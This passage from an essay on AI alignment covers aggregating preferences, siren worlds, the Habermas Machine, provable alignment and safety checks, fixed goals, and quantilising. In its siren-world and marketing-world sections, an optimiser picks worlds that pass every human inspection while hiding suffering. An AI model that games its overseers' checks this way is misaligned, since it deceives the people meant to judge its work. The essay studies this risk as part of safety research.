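Larger samples don't avoid Arrow's theorem either. Qiu considers questions with at least three possible answers, which people rank, and allows any set of rankings to be a candidate. He shows that no procedure can then satisfy sampled versions of unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives while also reaching a stable verdict whenever people aren't evenly split. The impossibility remains even if the candidates are restricted, as long as some question has three answers of which any two can always swap places without changing anything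 else.

### Worlds chosen for how they look

Asking more people to rate a world doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds" argument describes how this could happen. He imagines an evil superintelligence that we allow only to design future worlds and show them to us. If we like one, the machine has to build exactly what it designed. It can still do harm by choosing which worlds to show. A future is far more complicated than any set of checks we could run on it, so the machine can design one that passes them all but contains vast suffering where nobody will look. Armstrong thinks he might fall for such a world himself. It could seem strange at first, but he might gradually come to feel that he was learning from it what goodness means, and find a satisfying answer to every doubt.

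Siren worlds are possible worlds whether or not the evil machine designs them, so a search for the world that best passes our checks could find one. It could also find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, which may hide nothing terrible but ranks first because it is so good at impressing inspectors. Suppose one world contains happy people who live as they please, and another contains puppets whose controller can make them appear happy in whatever way the inspectors measure. The second world will probably score higher. Adding another check changes what the winning world must look like, but the search still selects for passing checks.

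Some readers objected that this shows only that a highly rated world can be bad, which is also true of a world picked at random. They reasonably wanted a reason to think that top-rated worlds are bad more often than random ones. The answer depends on how well the checks track real quality among the highest-scoring worlds, where there is the least evidence.

The argument applies to a candidate function if its builders fitted it to people's reactions to descriptions. The function's best world is then the one whose description people would like most. The argument applies less directly to a function of what the world actually contains, but the builders would still need a way to confirm that they had written the right function.

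Inspectors could choose for themselves which parts of the world to look at, so that a designer couldn't hide suffering by controlling the tour. Suppose a world has a hundred billion inhabitants, ten million of whom live in agony. If the inspectors examine 1,000 lives at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that they find none of the victims. They would have to examine about 30,000 lives for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Examining that many is feasible, but the inspectors must be able to recognise agony, and a world with fewer victims would need a larger sample.

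### A perfect but fake reality

In the comments on Ruthenis's post, the proposal to give every mind a simulated paradise led to a longer dispute about whether it matters that the paradise is fake. One commenter argued that it matters only if people can see through the illusion. A machine could move someone into a simulation overnight, and their life would go very well from then on. The commenter added that we already overrule some wishes for people's own good, as when a heartbroken teenager demands to die.

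An opponent replied that, after reflection, the teenager wouldn't want to die, whereas most people would still reject the simulation. They care about what the world contains as well as how it feels, so they would refuse to press a button that made them falsely believe everything was fine. The first commenter then compared two offers. In one, a machine takes you to a distant planet where you will thrive, and in the other, it only makes you believe that it has. The commenter argued that the second isn't obviously worse, because your brain has the same experiences either way.

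The comparison shows that the two worlds feel the same, but people can still prefer one to the other. A parent who would rather have a living child than a convincing imitation isn't mistaken about their own experiences. Ruthenis's target concerns preferences, so the fake paradise's rank depends on how people rate it, and many would rate it low.

The inhabitants of the real paradise and the fake one would give identical answers to any survey, so asking them can't distinguish the two worlds. A test therefore has to survey people outside the fake world who know that it is fake. If the description they are given leaves that out, the fake paradise is a siren world for anyone who cares about reality.

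Another commenter worried that people might want their own actions to matter, which no machine that gives them everything could provide. The commenter proposed that the machine take the action people would most want a machine to take, instead of building the world they would like best. If people preferred to be left with their own problems, the machine would shut down. A function of complete worlds can in principle express this preference too, because a world includes its history, but a description of only the finished world would leave out who built it.

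### Statements that a group can endorse

Researchers have tested the search for something most people can accept, using short texts instead of worlds. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to select a statement. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

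The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly, whose members were demographically representative of the country, gave similar results.

These results are encouraging for finding statements that a group can share. But a statement is short enough for everybody to read in full, usually concerns a single question, and can gain support by being vague. The pizza-lover and the seafood-lover could both endorse "everyone should have good food", and so could people who want very different worlds. A world has to settle every detail that such a sentence leaves open. A group that regrets its statement can also write another, but it may not get a second chance once an optimiser has built a world.

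### Policies that are probably approximately aligned

Even a well-tested function is dangerous if the machine has a poor understanding of how its actions affect the world. Berdoz and Wattenhofer study this problem for an AI system that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. At each step, the system takes an action, the society moves to a new state *s*, and the state has a social welfare *W(s)*, which combines everyone's utilities. The value of a policy *π* from a starting state *s₀* is

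*V^π(s₀) = E[W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …]*,

where *E* stands for the expected value and *γ*, a number below one, gives later states less weight. The policy is probably approximately aligned if, for any starting state, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*V^π(s₀) ≥ V\*(s₀) − ε*,

where *V\** is the highest value that any policy could achieve.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists, and that a computer could in principle carry it out, if there is a sufficiently accurate model of how society responds to each action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's must always be below

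*ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔV²)*,

where *ΔV* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. Their proof constructs the policy. For each available action, the system simulates many possible next states, asks a random sample of people to rate them, and repeats the process from those states for a number of steps. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The condition is strict. Suppose *γ* is 0.95, which gives a horizon of roughly 20 steps, and we accept a loss of up to 10 per cent of *ΔV*. If an event really has a 50 per cent chance, the model's probability for it must be within about 0.006 percentage points of that. Even with a perfect model, two available actions and a *δ* of 5 per cent, the formulas in the proof require ratings from about five billion people when *W* is the average utility, and each person would have to rate billions of simulated states. A better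 algorithm might need far fewer ratings, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that such policies could be the main tool for social decisions.

The theorem also assumes that the population and everyone's utilities stay the same, and that people can observe and evaluate an entire state of society. This last assumption excludes siren worlds by definition. The guarantee is relative to the aggregate *W*, so it is only as good as the choice of *W*.

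### Blocking destructive actions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose a weaker standard, for systems whose inner workings nobody understands. A policy is safe if, with high probability, every action it might take leads to states from which some policy could still achieve an expected value of at least *ω*. Before the system acts, a separate check estimates the value of each action and blocks those that fall below

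*γω + U_max + α*,

where *U_max* is the highest possible utility and *α* allows for errors in the estimates. The value of an action is the welfare of the next state plus *γ* times the value of everything after it. Since the next state contributes at most *U_max*, an action above the threshold must leave a future worth at least *ω*.

This standard can work with a less accurate model, but it blocks more actions. With a very poor model, the check would block everything and the system would stop. The standard also protects only the possibility of a good future, so a system could keep people miserable year after year and still count as safe, as long as some other policy could always put things right.

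### A goal that nobody can revise

All these checks happen before the machine starts, and its goal never changes afterwards. nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, argues that this fixed goal makes the machine very dangerous, even if the goal is close to what people want. A powerful maximiser pushes the world to an extreme, so it could make life hell in every respect that its goal leaves out.

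Nostalgebraist also doesn't think anyone could write down human values once and for all. A child who loves spaceships at eight might study astronautical engineering at eighteen and do research in theoretical physics at thirty. Each interest grew out of the one before, but the eight-year-old couldn't have described the last one. A machine with a fixed goal would have the abilities of the thirty-year-old, and eventually far greater ones, but would use them all to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might understand that the idea was naive and still have no reason to change it.

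Ruthenis replies that the function would have an enormous class of optima, which leaves people and societies room to change. He adds that a mind with a fixed goal could also develop as a person, if many different states of that mind served the goal equally well. One commenter on nostalgebraist's essay suggested that the distinction between minds with fixed goals and minds that develop isn't sharp. A machine with the fixed goal of making paperclips could learn from people that a paperclip is something for holding paper together, not just a piece of bent wire. Another commenter defended fixed goals, arguing that minds with them would be the best at achieving anything, including what humanity wants, so never building one would waste most of what the universe could offer.

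A goal that refers to what people want, as in the commenter's example, could answer much of nostalgebraist's objection, because its content could change as people learn. But it would also give the machine a reason to influence what they want. If the goal instead lists the acceptable worlds, its builders have to anticipate every change that people might later welcome.

The size of Ruthenis's class also makes testing harder. Every optimum has to pass the rank criterion, and there are too many to check one by one. If 298 optima picked at random all passed, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one per cent of the class would fail. But we can't assume the machine would pick at random, and the worst optimum might be the easiest to reach.

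### Stopping short of the maximum

If the highest-rated worlds are the hardest to check, the machine could be a satisficer, which looks for a world that is good enough instead of the best one. Armstrong suggests setting the standard at something like "that's really great" and picking at random among the worlds that meet it. Some of these would be siren worlds, but he expects ordinary good worlds to far outnumber them. One of his readers suggested searching one world at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one.

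The number of worlds in the search matters as much as the standard. Suppose one world in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren world. A search through a billion worlds would find about 1,000 acceptable ones and have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a siren. A search through every possible world would certainly include some sirens. Armstrong therefore suggests limiting the search to the results of, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions that we think are important. That gives about 33 million worlds, which are much more likely to include a good one than 33 million random worlds. The method fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on a machine that optimises for impressing us.

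The random choice is essential. A machine that only has to reach a threshold may still maximise, since the highest-rated world is also good enough. It may even have a reason to maximise if its goal is to be as certain as possible of reaching the threshold.

Quantilising, a method due to Jessica Taylor, makes the random choice precise. The designers choose a base distribution, for example over what people would ordinarily do. The machine then draws at random, using the base probabilities, from the share *q* of worlds that score highest on *U*. Suppose the base distribution covers a million equally likely worlds, and *U* ranks them all correctly except for ten disastrous ones, which it puts at the top:

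| Method | Chance of a disaster | Average percentile otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 100% | none |
| Quantilising, top 0.1% | 1% | 99.95 |
| Quantilising, top 1% | 0.1% | 99.5 |
| Quantilising, top 10% | 0.01% | 95 |
| Drawing from all worlds | 0.001% | 50 |

Unlike a maximiser, a quantiliser cannot make any world more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The same limit therefore applies to every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

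The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for correlated proxies is also useful here. Suppose *U* is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.99 with *W* under the base distribution. Drawing from the top 3 per cent by *U* then guarantees an expected *W* at least about 1.5 standard deviations above average. For the top 0.1 per cent, the bound allows an expected *W* below average, because stronger selection gives rare errors more influence.

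A quantiliser can be enough to meet the rank criterion without finding the maximum of *U*. If the depth is one per cent and *U* orders worlds much as most people do, a world from the top one per cent of *U* will be near the top one per cent for most people. However, that world may be far less valuable than the best one. The result also depends on the base distribution, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a reference set. If the distribution covers only what people would ordinarily do, the machine can't find a world much better than the best one those actions would produce.

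The limit on harm also weakens if the machine quantilises each decision separately. Drawing from the top one per cent can make a bad decision 100 times as likely, so a disaster that takes ten such decisions in a row could become 100¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the original limit, the machine would have to draw one complete plan at the start, including how to respond to whatever it learns later.
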